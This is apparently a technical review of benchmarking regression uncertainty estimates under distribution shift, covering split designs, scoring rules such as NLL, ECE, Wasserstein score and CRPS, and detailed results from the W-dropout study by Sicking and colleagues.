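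Jain and colleagues simulated a DNA search that began with 200 random sequences from below the label cutoff. In each of 30 rounds, the program picked ten more, ranking candidates by predicted binding plus the disagreement between ensemble members. The researchers scored the search by the gap between the best sequence it found and the best in the whole dataset. This score measures whether the uncertainty estimates lead to good choices, so a model can do well without perfect calibration. The training set also becomes less truncated as the search goes on, because the program adds each sequence it picks with its measured label, even when that label is above the cutoff.

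A single label-based test is harsher than a real search in one respect. It deletes every label above the cutoff c, whereas a laboratory keeps all its measurements, including those that are high by chance. At an input whose average label equals c, the test removes half of the measurements a laboratory would have.

Repeated measurements reduce the problem. If the laboratory breaks four specimens of each mixture and the tester uses their average strength as the label, the noise standard deviation halves, so the sorting depends more on the recipe. The average is also a more useful label because an engineer wants a recipe that is reliably strong.

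### Does the label depend on the direction?

PCA splits avoid selecting data by label, but because the first principal component is computed without the labels, it may be only weakly related to them. If so, splitting along that component gives the model unfamiliar test inputs without making their labels any harder to predict.

Thakur and colleagues adapted the gap splits of Foong and colleagues by withholding the middle third of the data along six features that correlate strongly with the label, including cement and superplasticizer content in the concrete dataset. They chose these features because they argue that if a feature is useless for prediction, "any model need not have increased uncertainty in the gap".

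Their results suggest that correlation alone is not enough. In the superplasticizer gap, an ordinary ensemble's typical error was 7.5 MPa, compared with 4.4 MPa on test data from outside the gap, and its epistemic uncertainty more than doubled. But for the number of rooms in the Boston housing data, all nine methods had lower average epistemic uncertainty inside the gap than outside. Lorsung, who reports the same experiment, counts this as a failure to detect the gap. However, the ensemble's error rose only from 2.8 to 3.0 thousand dollars, so it isn't clear that its uncertainty should have grown. The middle third of a feature's values can span a narrow range, which a model can interpolate across easily even if the feature matters.

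Correlation can also miss a relevant feature because it measures only linear relationships. If the label is high at both extremes of a feature and low in the middle, the correlation between them may be near zero.

In a DNA experiment by Jain and colleagues, the effect of the shift depended heavily on which sequences were held out. They trained ensembles on 300 sequences and tested them both on the strongest binders and on sequences in which more than 80% of the positions are G or C, two of the four DNA letters. A standard ensemble had an average NLL of 0.75 on the strongest binders, against −0.43 on ordinary test data. On the sequences rich in G and C, its average NLL was −0.69, slightly better than the −0.56 on ordinary test data. The unusual composition of these sequences did not worsen the score, so a good result on them is little evidence that σ would grow when the errors do.

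A model's uncertainty can reasonably grow along a direction that does not affect the label. Lorsung gives an example with two inputs in which the label is the cube of the first and does not depend on the second. With a general-purpose kernel, a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows wherever data are missing, including along the second input. With a kernel that encodes that the second input is irrelevant, its uncertainty stays constant in that direction. Both responses are reasonable given what each model assumes. A calibration score would favour the model with the specialised kernel, because errors do not grow along the second input, but nothing in the general-purpose model's assumptions rules out that this input starts to matter beyond the training range.

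Testers can check whether a component is related to the label before they train the models being tested. In the ten-mixture example, position on the first component has a correlation of 0.85 with strength, so a PCA split along it tests a shift relevant to strength. The correlation is only −0.14 for the perpendicular direction. Because correlation can miss curved relationships, testers could also compare how well a flexible model predicts the label with and without the component.

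Sorting by a predicted label would combine the advantages of both splits. The tester would predict each row's label with a model trained on other rows, sort the rows by these predictions, and withhold a chunk as usual. A row's position would depend on its inputs and not on its own noise, so p(y|x) would stay essentially the same, and the label would vary along the sorted list to the extent that the first model can predict it. The top chunk would contain the wines whose chemistry predicts a high score, whatever score the tasters gave them.

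## How are uncertainty estimates scored on shifted data?

Most scores for σ use the normalised residual,

r = (μ − y)/σ,

which is the error measured in predicted standard deviations. If the model is calibrated, these residuals follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sicking and colleagues use five scores, each of which can miss a failure that another one reveals.

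### Error and likelihood

The root-mean-square error, RMSE = √(average of (μ − y)²), does not depend on σ. It is still worth reporting because it shows whether the shift made prediction harder. If the RMSE is no higher on the withheld chunk than on a random test set, σ does not have to be larger there overall.

The negative log-likelihood combines error and uncertainty:

NLL = average of [log σ + (μ − y)²/(2σ²)].

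The full formula also has a constant of 0.92, which Sicking and colleagues leave out. The first term rises with σ and the second falls, so for a single error the NLL is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. An error of 1 gives an NLL of 0.5 if σ is 1, 2.3 if σ is 10, about 48 if σ is 0.1, and about 4,995 if σ is 0.01. One such point can dominate an average. If 999 test points each score −0.5 and one scores 4,995, the average is 4.5.

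The NLL also depends on how noisy the data are. A perfectly calibrated model with the same σ everywhere has an expected NLL of log σ + 0.5, which is −1.80 for σ = 0.1 and 0.28 for σ = 0.8. If a shift triples both the errors and σ, the NLL rises by log 3, or about 1.1, even though calibration is unchanged. A higher NLL on shifted data therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates are bad. Converting concrete strengths from ksi to MPa also adds 1.9 to every model's NLL, so only differences between models on the same rows and in the same units are easy to interpret.

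Sicking and colleagues criticise the NLL for mixing accuracy with calibration. In their example, two models both predict a σ of 1. The first has errors of 0, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, and the second has errors of 0.5, −0.4, 0, −1.9 and −0.7. The second set is much more typical of a standard normal distribution, but the first has the lower NLL (0.9 against 1.4, with the constant included). This is a good reason not to treat the NLL as a measure of calibration, but a weaker reason not to rank models by it. The first model makes better predictions, and reducing its σ to match its errors would lower its NLL further, to −1.3.

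### Scores for calibration alone

The expected calibration error (ECE) converts each residual to a quantile of the standard normal distribution, Φ(r). A calibrated model's quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester divides this range into B equal bins, finds the share pⱼ of test points in each bin, and adds up the deviations:

ECE = Σ |pⱼ − 1/B|.

Suppose B is 10 and σ is so small that nearly every residual is very large relative to it. If positive and negative errors are equally common, half the points land in the lowest bin and half in the highest. Each of these two bins contributes 0.4 and each of the eight empty bins contributes 0.1, for a total of 1.6. The ECE levels off near this value, rising only from 1.40 when σ is too small by a factor of 10 to 1.58 when it is too small by a factor of 100. If σ is far too large, the points crowd into the two middle bins and the total again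 approaches 1.6, so the ECE does not show whether σ is too small or too large.

The maximum expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins, B, and equals 2 − 4/B when positive and negative errors are balanced. Sicking and colleagues report an ECE of 1.73 for one method on artificial, symmetric noise. This is above the ten-bin maximum of 1.6, which suggests that they used more than ten bins.

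The ECE can also look good despite a few extreme errors, because it counts an extreme residual the same as any other in its bin. On the abalone data, single parametric networks had an ECE of 0.25, one of the better results in the study, but an NLL of 205 million.

Sicking and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein score (WS) in their companion paper to avoid this saturation. It is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the residuals and a standard normal distribution, or the average distance that the residuals would have to move to take on that shape. To approximate it, the tester sorts the N residuals and pairs each with the matching quantile of the normal distribution:

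WS ≈ average of |r₍ᵢ₎ − zᵢ|, where zᵢ = Φ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/N).

If the residuals are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation k, the score is 0.80 × |k − 1|. It is therefore about 7 when σ is 10 times too small and 79 when σ is 100 times too small. Bias also raises the score. If predictions are one σ too high on average but the spread is right, the score is 1.

The score approaches 0.80 when σ is far too large, not 1 as Sicking and colleagues say. The residuals are then all close to zero, so the distance is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The limit is 1 for the 2-Wasserstein distance, which they use in their training method and which takes the square root of the average squared movement. The difference matters for scores between 0.80 and 1. If errors are symmetric around zero, a score of 0.9 means that at least some values of σ are too small, but a reader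 who believed the limit was 1 might think they were too large.

The expected tail loss (ETL) is the mean of the |r| values above their 99% quantile, so it measures only the worst cases. For a calibrated model it is 2.89. The other 99% of points affect the score only by setting the threshold, so a model can have a good ETL because its σ is far too large everywhere. A large |r| can also come from a harmless error. An error of 0.5 MPa with σ = 0.01 gives |r| = 50, while an error of 20 MPa with σ = 2 gives 10. Sicking and colleagues checked for this and found their largest |r| values corresponded, on average, to large absolute errors.

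The table compares the scores for a model whose errors follow a standard normal distribution, so the correct σ is 1 and the RMSE is 1 in every row.

| Predicted σ | NLL | ECE (ten bins) | WS | ETL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 47.7 | 1.40 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4,995 | 1.58 | 79 | 289 |

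ECE penalizes a σ that is ten times too large more than one that is ten times too small. The NLL and the Wasserstein score penalize the small σ more, which is more useful when overconfidence is the main danger.

### Mixed and small test sets

The ECE and the Wasserstein score pool all the residuals, so overestimates and underestimates of σ can partly cancel. Suppose σ is twice the correct size for the half of a chunk nearest the training data and two-thirds of the correct size for the far half. The ECE is 0.62 for the near half and 0.39 for the far half when they are scored separately, but only 0.18 for the whole chunk.

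Small chunks inflate the ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance makes the bins uneven and the ECE counts every deviation as positive. With ten bins, such a model has an expected ECE of about 0.42 on 31 points, the size of a chunk in the yacht dataset, and about 0.08 on 1,000 points. Its Wasserstein score is about 0.2 on 31 points and 0.04 on 1,000. Averaging over chunks does not remove this excess, because it is positive in every chunk. The tester can estimate it by drawing artificial labels from the model's predicted distributions and scoring the model on them. The ETL rests on too little data in a 31-point chunk, where the worst 1% is a single point.

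### Why the mean and the median can disagree

Sicking and colleagues average each score over the folds of a dataset, then summarise the 14 datasets by both the mean and the median, which can rank methods differently. On random test sets, single parametric networks had a worse mean NLL than ensembles of ordinary networks (14.7 million against 6.2) but a better median (0.15 against 4.6). The ensembles, whose σ comes only from disagreement between members, had the better NLL on eight datasets and the parametric networks on six.

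The abalone dataset accounts for nearly all of the 14.7 million mean, which may be partly arbitrary. The parametric networks' Wasserstein score on abalone was about 31 million, so |r| must have averaged about 31 million too. The average of r² is at least the square of the average of |r|, so by the formula above the NLL on abalone should have exceeded 400 trillion. It was 205 million, possibly because the code added a small constant to σ² to prevent division by zero. If so, the mean shows that the method failed badly, but its exact size depends on the constant.

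The median score describes performance on a typical dataset and doesn't reflect how bad the worst ones are, so it can favour overconfident models. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 100,000 small test sets drawn from a standard normal distribution. It compares the true model with one whose standard deviation is only 0.85, scoring each on how well it predicts the 99th percentile. With four points per test set, the true model had the better mean score, but the narrow model had the better median and scored better on most test sets. This happened because few test sets contained one of the rare high values on which the narrow model scores badly. With 100 points per test set, all the criteria selected the true model.

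Corani and colleagues therefore recommend the mean, after scaling the scores to make datasets comparable. Their argument is sound for estimating expected loss, but their benchmarks contain thousands of time series. With only 14 datasets, one extreme score can largely determine the mean. Reporting every dataset's score avoids having to choose a single summary statistic.

### Other scores in recent work

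The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that a scoring rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. The NLL is strictly proper. Squared error is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on the mean. The ECE and the Wasserstein score are not proper. Suppose a model predicts the average strength for every concrete mixture, whatever its recipe, with σ equal to the standard deviation of all strengths. If strengths are normally distributed, this useless model has a perfect ECE and Wasserstein score on random test data.

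Another strictly proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same units as the label, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. For a Gaussian forecast with an error of 1, the CRPS is 0.94 when σ = 0.1 and 0.99 when σ = 0.01, while the negative log-likelihood (NLL) rises from 48 to 4,995. One overconfident point therefore cannot dominate the average CRPS, but extreme overconfidence is also hard to detect.

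Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the CRPS tends to penalize overestimating σ more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the mean is correct, doubling σ raises the expected CRPS twice as much as halving it. The NLL has the opposite asymmetry for normal distributions, where doubling σ adds 0.32 and halving it adds 0.81. The CRPS is therefore a poor choice as the only score for an interpolation or extrapolation test meant to catch overconfidence. The choice of score also affected rankings of real Covid-19 forecasts, where teams with wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high by NLL as by CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues also show that, under distribution shift, a forecaster can sometimes improve the expected score by reporting something other than their honest forecast.

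Bolin and Wallin (2019) point out in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that the CRPS also gives more weight to uncertain cases. A calibrated normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56σ, so a test point with σ = 10 contributes ten times as much as one with σ = 1. The points farthest from the training data can therefore dominate the average in an extrapolation test. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version that avoids this. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes another alternative, the continuous ranked logarithmic score, as combining the CRPS's sensitivity to distance with a logarithmic penalty. This score gives more weight than the CRPS to outcomes to which the model assigned very low probability.

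Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, compared models on 101 regression datasets and found that the ranking changed with the scoring rule. They recommend reporting several proper scores and choosing the main one according to which errors matter in the application. They also combined results across datasets by average rank and by average standardised score, and the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.97. However, standardising within each dataset limits the effect of a single extremely bad score, so this agreement does not show whether to use the mean or the median for raw NLLs.

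### Growth, detection and calibration

People who say a model "knows when it doesn't know" often treat three separate questions as one: whether σ grows on new inputs, whether it separates new inputs from familiar ones, and whether it matches the size of the errors.

The tester measures growth by dividing the average σ on the shifted data by the average σ on familiar data. The measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a larger σ than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Neither measure uses the labels. Multiplying every σ by 1,000 would ruin the calibration without changing either measure.

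Suppose a model gives familiar concrete mixtures a σ between 3.8 and 4.2 MPa, and its typical error on them is 4 MPa. For new mixtures, σ is between 5.5 and 6.5 MPa, and the typical error is 18 MPa. The AUROC is 1 because every new mixture has a larger σ than every familiar one. But the average σ is only 1.5 times as large for the new mixtures, while the typical error is 4.5 times as large. If the errors on new mixtures are normally distributed around zero, only about 26% of the true strengths fall within one σ of the prediction and about 50% within two, instead of 68% and 95%, and the Wasserstein score is 1.6.

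An engineer could still use this model to decide which mixtures to send to the laboratory, since that requires only a warning that a mixture is unfamiliar. But using σ to set a safety margin would be dangerous, because the margin would be about a third of what it should be. Comparing the growth in σ with the growth in RMSE reveals this problem if σ was the right size on familiar data.

Sicking and colleagues found that the σ of MC dropout rose as inputs moved beyond the training region. But its average Wasserstein score was worse on sorted splits (1.21) than on random test sets (0.64), though label selection may account for part of the difference.

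In *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (2021), Schmähling, Martin and Elster avoided label selection by generating data from known functions. In one experiment, they trained networks on inputs between −4 and 4 and tested them on inputs between −6 and 6. Outside the training range, the networks' uncertainty grew but was often too small to cover the true function.

They also fitted a reference model with the correct functional form, leaving only the coefficients to be estimated. In a second experiment, with a polynomial, this model's uncertainty was barely visible on their plots even outside the training range, yet its 95% intervals cover the true function 95% of the time by construction. The deep-learning methods had wider intervals but covered the function poorly at the test point examined outside that range. A small σ far from the training data is therefore not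 a fault if there is good reason to expect the model's errors to be small there.

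## How did nine uncertainty methods do on fourteen datasets?

All nine methods that Sicking and colleagues compared had larger errors and worse ECE on sorted splits than on random ones. Of the nine, W-dropout, a form of dropout introduced in the study, had the best average on every uncertainty score. On the sorted splits, however, plain MC dropout was so close on two of the three scores that the difference means little.

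The study began as *Second-Moment Loss* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020), which used a different training method. *Machine Learning* received the rewritten version, with W-dropout, in December 2021 and published it online in September 2022. The results therefore cover methods that were current in 2020 and 2021, and they don't include tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables.

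### Datasets, networks and methods

The 14 datasets have between 4 and 90 features. Every network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Sicking and colleagues trained them for 1,000 passes through the data on the six smallest datasets and 150 on the others.

The labels were standardised, so a model that always predicts the average label has an RMSE of about 1 on a random test set. W-dropout's RMSE ranged from 0.075 on the yacht and energy datasets to 0.886 on the diabetes dataset. An ordinary network without uncertainty scored 0.971 on diabetes, barely better than always predicting the average. Overfitting is a likely reason, because the diabetes dataset has 442 rows and training made 1,000 passes over the data.

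| Method | Source of σ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Disagreement among five networks that predict only μ |
| Parametric network | A second output of the network |
| Evidential regression | Outputs that describe a distribution over possible values of μ and σ |
| Parametric ensemble | The outputs of five parametric networks, plus their disagreement |
| Parametric dropout | The outputs of a parametric network, plus their spread under dropout |
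| MC dropout | The spread of random sub-networks, plus a constant |
| Concrete dropout | As MC dropout, but training also sets the share of neurons to drop |
| SWAG | The spread of networks drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the weights during the second half of training |
| W-dropout | The spread of random sub-networks, which training matches to the noise |

### The W-dropout loss

MC dropout trains every random sub-network to hit the same labels. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sub-networks' predictions, their average squared error is (μ − y)² + σ². Training therefore shrinks the spread along with the error, even where the data are noisy. W-dropout runs five random sub-networks at each training step and minimises

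(μ − y)² + [σ − √((μ − y)² + σ²)]².

This approximates the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, one for the sub-networks' predictions and one for the labels at that input. The first term improves the prediction. The second pulls σ towards an estimate of the noise. That estimate has to come partly from the sub-networks because the training data usually contain only one label per input.

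The second term of the formula keeps falling as σ grows. With an error of 1, it is 1 when σ is 0, about 0.17 when σ is 1, and about 0.03 when σ is 3. By itself, this term would never stop σ from growing. The first term limits σ because there are few sub-networks. The mean of five random predictions has a variance of σ²/5, which adds to the squared error in that term. More sub-networks would weaken this limit, which may explain why the ECE on training data rose when Sicking and colleagues increased the number of sub-networks from 4 to 20. They interpret the rise as overestimated noise. They found no clear effect on test data.

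An artificial dataset shows how the loss helps when noise varies with the input. Its labels are pure noise, strong in the middle of the input range and weak at the ends. W-dropout had an NLL of −0.33, close to the −0.37 of a parametric network. MC dropout scored 1.72 because it adds the same constant at every input, which cannot match the changing noise. The ordinary ensemble scored about 11,400. Its σ came only from differences between its five networks, which were small because all five predicted the average label of zero.

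### From random to sorted splits

Each cell below gives the average over the 14 datasets, first for random test sets and then for sorted splits.

| Method | RMSE | NLL | ECE | WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.456 → 0.641 | 7.70 → 27.6 | 0.828 → 1.138 | 1.85 → 3.82 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.407 → 0.599 | 6.18 → 14.1 | 0.796 → 0.988 | 1.63 → 2.55 |
| Parametric network | 0.447 → 0.632 | 14.7 million → 15.0 million | 0.614 → 0.968 | 2.10 million → 1.55 million |
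| Evidential regression | 0.442 → 0.611 | 2.84 → 6.29 | 0.626 → 0.941 | 49.2 → 44.4 |
| Parametric ensemble | 0.418 → 0.594 | 0.307 → 1,448 | 0.515 → 0.783 | 0.542 → 5.89 |
| Parametric dropout | 0.420 → 0.591 | 0.250 → 397 | 0.565 → 0.823 | 0.433 → 3.22 |
| MC dropout | 0.412 → 0.589 | 0.190 → 2.330 | 0.788 → 0.923 | 0.643 → 1.207 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.436 → 0.621 | 1.51 → 13.8 | 0.669 → 0.963 | 0.964 → 2.109 |
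| W-dropout | 0.421 → 0.615 | −0.428 → 2.287 | 0.501 → 0.763 | 0.430 → 1.203 |

The shift raised every method's RMSE by a similar amount, between 38% and 47%. The methods differed far more in whether σ grew in proportion to the errors. W-dropout's NLL rose by 2.7, but it would have risen by only about 0.4 if its errors and its σ had both grown by 46% on every dataset.

On the sorted splits, the average Wasserstein score improved for single parametric networks and for evidential regression because it depends on a few enormous residuals, which happened to be somewhat smaller there. The improvement doesn't reflect better uncertainty estimates, and the ECE worsened for both methods.

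W-dropout and MC dropout differ on average by 0.04 in NLL and 0.004 in Wasserstein score on the sorted splits. Sicking and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages, and the 14 datasets are very different, so gaps this small don't justify choosing one method over the other. W-dropout has a clearly better ECE than MC dropout but a slightly worse RMSE.

On random test sets, the gap in NLL was 0.62, and W-dropout beat MC dropout on 12 of the 14 datasets. A likely reason for the difference is that W-dropout learns how noisy each part of the training data is, which helps much more on test points from the same regions than on points from elsewhere.

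### A few failures behind the averages

The parametric ensemble had the second-best ECE on the sorted splits but the second-worst NLL, which a few extreme residuals can ruin.

The average of 1,448 appears to combine 56 results, one for each of the 14 datasets in each of four settings (interpolation and extrapolation, by label and by principal component). A single result of about 81,000 would produce that average even if the other 55 were zero. A model scores that badly when its errors are around 400 times its σ. The parametric ensemble, parametric dropout, MC dropout and W-dropout perform comparably by median NLL. Sicking and colleagues conclude that most methods perform poorly "once in a while".

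Scores for individual datasets are published only for the random test sets, but they show how much a ranking by averages can depend on one or two datasets. The parametric ensemble had a better NLL than W-dropout on eight of the 14 datasets, including seven of the eight larger ones. Parametric dropout had a better NLL than W-dropout on nine, and its average is worse mainly because its NLL on the red wine dataset was 11.1. Over the other 13 datasets, it averaged −0.59, compared with −0.52 for W-dropout.

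W-dropout's main advantage on the random test sets was that it did not do very badly on any dataset. Its highest NLL was 2.4, on diabetes, whereas each of the other eight methods reached at least 6.0 on at least one dataset. This makes it a good fit for someone who has to pick one method for many unfamiliar problems. A user with a single large dataset might do better with a parametric ensemble, after checking it for extreme values of σ.

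W-dropout can also overestimate uncertainty. On the yacht data it had the worst ECE of the nine methods (1.11), with a Wasserstein score of 0.54. If the residuals were roughly normal, those scores correspond to a σ about three times too large, which makes accurate predictions look less useful than they are.

### The worst one per cent

Sicking and colleagues measured extreme overconfidence by calculating the expected tail loss of every trained model for three methods. Each cell in the table gives the mean over 110 models, followed by the value for the worst model.

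| Test set | Ideal | W-dropout | Parametric ensemble | Parametric dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.89; 3.01 | 4.68; 8.86 | 7.77; 31.1 | 6.24; 91.8 |
| PCA split | 2.89; 3.01 | 5.93; 18.4 | 9.78; 64.1 | 8.62; 93.5 |
| Label-based split | 2.89; 3.01 | 7.28; 93.6 | 86.8; 2,268 | 44.0; 1,224 |

None of the methods reaches the ideal value, even without a shift. PCA splits raise the mean modestly, by 26% to 38%. Label-based splits multiply the mean by 11 for the parametric ensemble and by 7 for parametric dropout, but by only 1.6 for W-dropout. More than one ensemble must have failed, because leaving out the worst one would lower the mean only from 87 to 67.

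The cutoff on the training labels explains some of the difference between the two kinds of split. But for most inputs its effect is only a few predicted standard deviations, which is too small to explain a model whose worst 1% of residuals average 2,268.

A more likely cause is the way a parametric network produces σ. Its last step is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which keeps the output positive. For negative z this is close to eᶻ, so it shrinks exponentially as z falls. If z is falling at the edge of the training data, it may keep falling beyond the edge, and σ then shrinks towards zero just where errors are growing. An ensemble is safe if even one member keeps a reasonable σ, because the ensemble averages the members' variances. It fails when σ shrinks in all five members and their predictions also agree. Sicking and colleagues also attribute the failures to the instability of the parametric networks,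 and they doubt that larger ensembles would fully solve the problem.

The tail results have two gaps. The 110 models cover 13 real datasets and two artificial ones, so the largest of the 14 real datasets appears to be missing. More importantly, Sicking and colleagues included only the three methods with the best ECE, reasoning that the tail is worth studying only if the uncertainty estimates are sound overall. This excludes MC dropout, which came closest to W-dropout on the sorted splits, so the results don't show whether W-dropout is the safer of the two.

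### Why σ can rise while calibration gets worse

Sicking and colleagues also plotted σ for individual points inside the training range and in the withheld range beyond it, using MC dropout and W-dropout on two datasets, along two directions of extrapolation. Average σ rose beyond the boundary for both methods, with more scatter for W-dropout. They take this as evidence that W-dropout approximately captures epistemic uncertainty, although its loss is designed to model only noise. They suggest that σ rises because both methods fit the sub-networks to the training data, and nothing makes their outputs agree elsewhere. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

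The plots show σ but not the errors, and the scores in the earlier tables show that σ did not rise enough to match the errors. One reason is that the sub-networks can share the same error. The networks in this study are piecewise linear, so far enough from the data each sub-network continues as a straight line. The spread between these lines grows in proportion to the distance from the data. If the true relation is curved, the shared error grows faster than the spread.

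Suppose the spread is 0.5 times the distance from the training data and the shared error is 0.5 times the distance squared.

| Distance | σ | Error | Error divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The error equals σ in the first row but is four times σ in the last. A plot of σ alone would still look reassuring, because σ itself quadruples over the same rows.

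The average σ of a bin of test points can also hide a few points with a very small σ, which can dominate the NLL even if the bin's average is higher than that of the training data.

### How much weight can the ranking bear?

Sicking and colleagues designed W-dropout, the splits and two of the scores, and they ran all the experiments. W-dropout's training loss and the Wasserstein score are distances from the same family, which could favour the method on that score. But W-dropout also had the best average ECE and NLL, even though the parametric networks train directly on the NLL.

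A more important concern is that the competing methods may have been trained poorly, at least on the California housing data. In the 2020 version, Sicking and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold on this dataset because the parametric networks and their ensembles trained unstably. The journal version gives one learning rate for all networks, and its single parametric networks had an RMSE of 0.674 on California housing, against 0.453 for an ordinary network and 0.448 for W-dropout. Poor training could explain part of that gap, and perhaps some of the parametric methods' failures elsewhere. A practitioner would probably notice such a problem and adjust the settings.

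The averages for sorted splits also combine interpolation with extrapolation, and label-based splits with PCA splits. If the four settings have equal weight, the two outer chunks contribute half of the average although they hold a fifth of the data (two-fifths with five chunks). Separate results appear only in plots, where several averages lie beyond the upper edge.

Sicking and colleagues report that RMSE was slightly worse for interpolation than for random test sets, and worse again for extrapolation. By average NLL, MC dropout, parametric dropout and W-dropout did best on both kinds of PCA split. On both kinds of label-based split, only MC dropout and W-dropout remained at the top, followed by evidential regression. The collapse of the parametric ensemble's average therefore occurs mainly on label-based splits. The code is public, so other researchers could rerun the study and publish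 a number for each dataset and split.

### The earlier version

*Second-Moment Loss* used the same kinds of split on 13 datasets, with smaller networks of 50 neurons per layer. Its training method divides the work between the full network and its random sub-networks. If f is the full network's prediction and f̃ is a sub-network's, the loss for one training point is

(f − y)² + β(|f̃ − f| − |f − y|)².

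The first term trains the full network to predict the label. The second trains each sub-network's prediction to differ from the full network's by the size of the full network's error. If the full network is off by 3, a sub-network's loss in the second term is zero when it predicts 3 above or 3 below the full network. The sub-networks' predictions therefore spread out where errors are large. Sicking and colleagues set β, the weight of the second term, to 0.5.

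On random test sets, this method was about as well calibrated as a parametric ensemble but needed one network instead of five. In their companion paper, Sicking and colleagues call its gains under shift "moderate improvements". The method overestimated σ on the yacht, energy and naval datasets, where errors are small.

The tail results follow the same pattern as in the journal version. The mean expected tail loss of the parametric ensemble rose from 5.0 on random test sets to 6.7 on PCA splits and 38.7 on label-based splits. For the second-moment loss, it rose from 3.8 to 4.6 and 5.2. The two versions come from the same research group and share most of their datasets, so this is not an independent replication. But the extreme failures of parametric ensembles on label-based splits did occur with more than one network size.

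MC dropout did much better in the journal version than in the 2020 version. In 2020, Sicking and colleagues described its Wasserstein scores as consistently weak, with similar results under shift. In the journal version, it nearly tied for first place under shift. The main change they describe in the method is that the journal version adds the constant to the spread of the sub-networks. On the artificial noise dataset, where the network size stayed the same, MC dropout's NLL fell from about 990 million to 1.72.

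A constant gives σ a minimum value, which prevents the near-zero values that cause the worst scores, but it contains no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Part of MC dropout's good result on the sorted splits may therefore come from this minimum rather than from detecting a shift. Adding a similar minimum to the parametric ensemble would be an easy way to test this, and might remove many of its failures.

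### Has anyone else used the protocol?

Later studies by de Mathelin and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues also sort the data before splitting it, but they use different cuts, and neither repeats the full set of ten-chunk tests by both label and principal component.

A paper that shares an author, Asja Fischer, with the W-dropout study doesn't either. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) used ten UCI datasets but created artificial unfamiliar inputs by adding about four standard deviations, with some random variation, to each feature of real data points. They compared three uncertainty estimates: an ensemble of ten networks, MC dropout, and a score based on how rarely the network's neurons had responded in the same way to familiar data. The neuron-based score correlated best with whether a point was real or artificial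 on six of the ten datasets.

This procedure takes even less work than a sorted split and leaves all the real data for training, but the artificial inputs have no measured labels. For example, moving every feature of a concrete mixture by four standard deviations gives a recipe that no laboratory has tested and that may be impossible to make. The test can therefore show whether uncertainty separates new inputs from familiar ones, but not whether σ matches the errors on the new inputs.

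Franke and colleagues compared uncertainty with errors on ordinary test data, and the neuron-based score had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. They regard this as a sign that the score responds to unfamiliarity rather than to noise. They also tuned its settings on points made in the same way as the artificial points used in the test, which may have improved its results in that test. A sorted split has measured labels, so it could show whether unfamiliar inputs with high scores also have large errors.

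## Is extrapolation always harder than interpolation?

Extrapolation isn't always harder. Withholding the ends of a dataset usually raises prediction errors more than withholding its middle, but the uncertainty estimate, σ, can fail worse when the middle is withheld. Some common methods can raise σ beyond the training range but not in a gap inside it.

### Withholding the ends

Sun and colleagues tested Gaussian processes on random splits and on PCA splits that withheld both ends. Their simplest kernel was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which makes the correlation between outputs fade smoothly with distance. On the Boston housing data, the RMSE with this kernel rose from 2.75 thousand dollars on random splits to 6.39 thousand on PCA splits, and the log-likelihood fell from −2.43 to −4.06. The log-likelihood is the negative of the NLL, so higher is better, and all values here include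 the constant of 0.92.

They also tried a spectral mixture kernel, which can represent repeating patterns, and their own neural kernel network, which adds and multiplies simple kernels to build one that suits the data. Each table cell gives the result on random splits first, then the result on the withheld ends.

| Dataset | RMSE, RBF | RMSE, spectral mixture | RMSE, neural kernel network | Log-likelihood, RBF |
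|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.75 → 6.39 | 2.98 → 8.60 | 2.51 → 4.66 | −2.43 → −4.06 |
| Concrete | 4.69 → 8.53 | 3.73 → 7.59 | 3.69 → 6.24 | −2.95 → −3.25 |
| Energy | 0.47 → 0.97 | 0.32 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.46 | −0.67 → −1.30 |
| Kin8nm | 0.068 → 0.093 | 0.061 → 0.065 | 0.067 → 0.086 | 1.29 → 1.00 |
| Power | 3.01 → 4.77 | 2.78 → 3.93 | 2.68 → 3.74 | −2.52 → −3.08 |
| Wine | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.72 → −1.08 |
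| Yacht | 0.45 → 1.19 | 0.44 → 1.74 | 0.31 → 0.53 | −0.71 → −2.90 |

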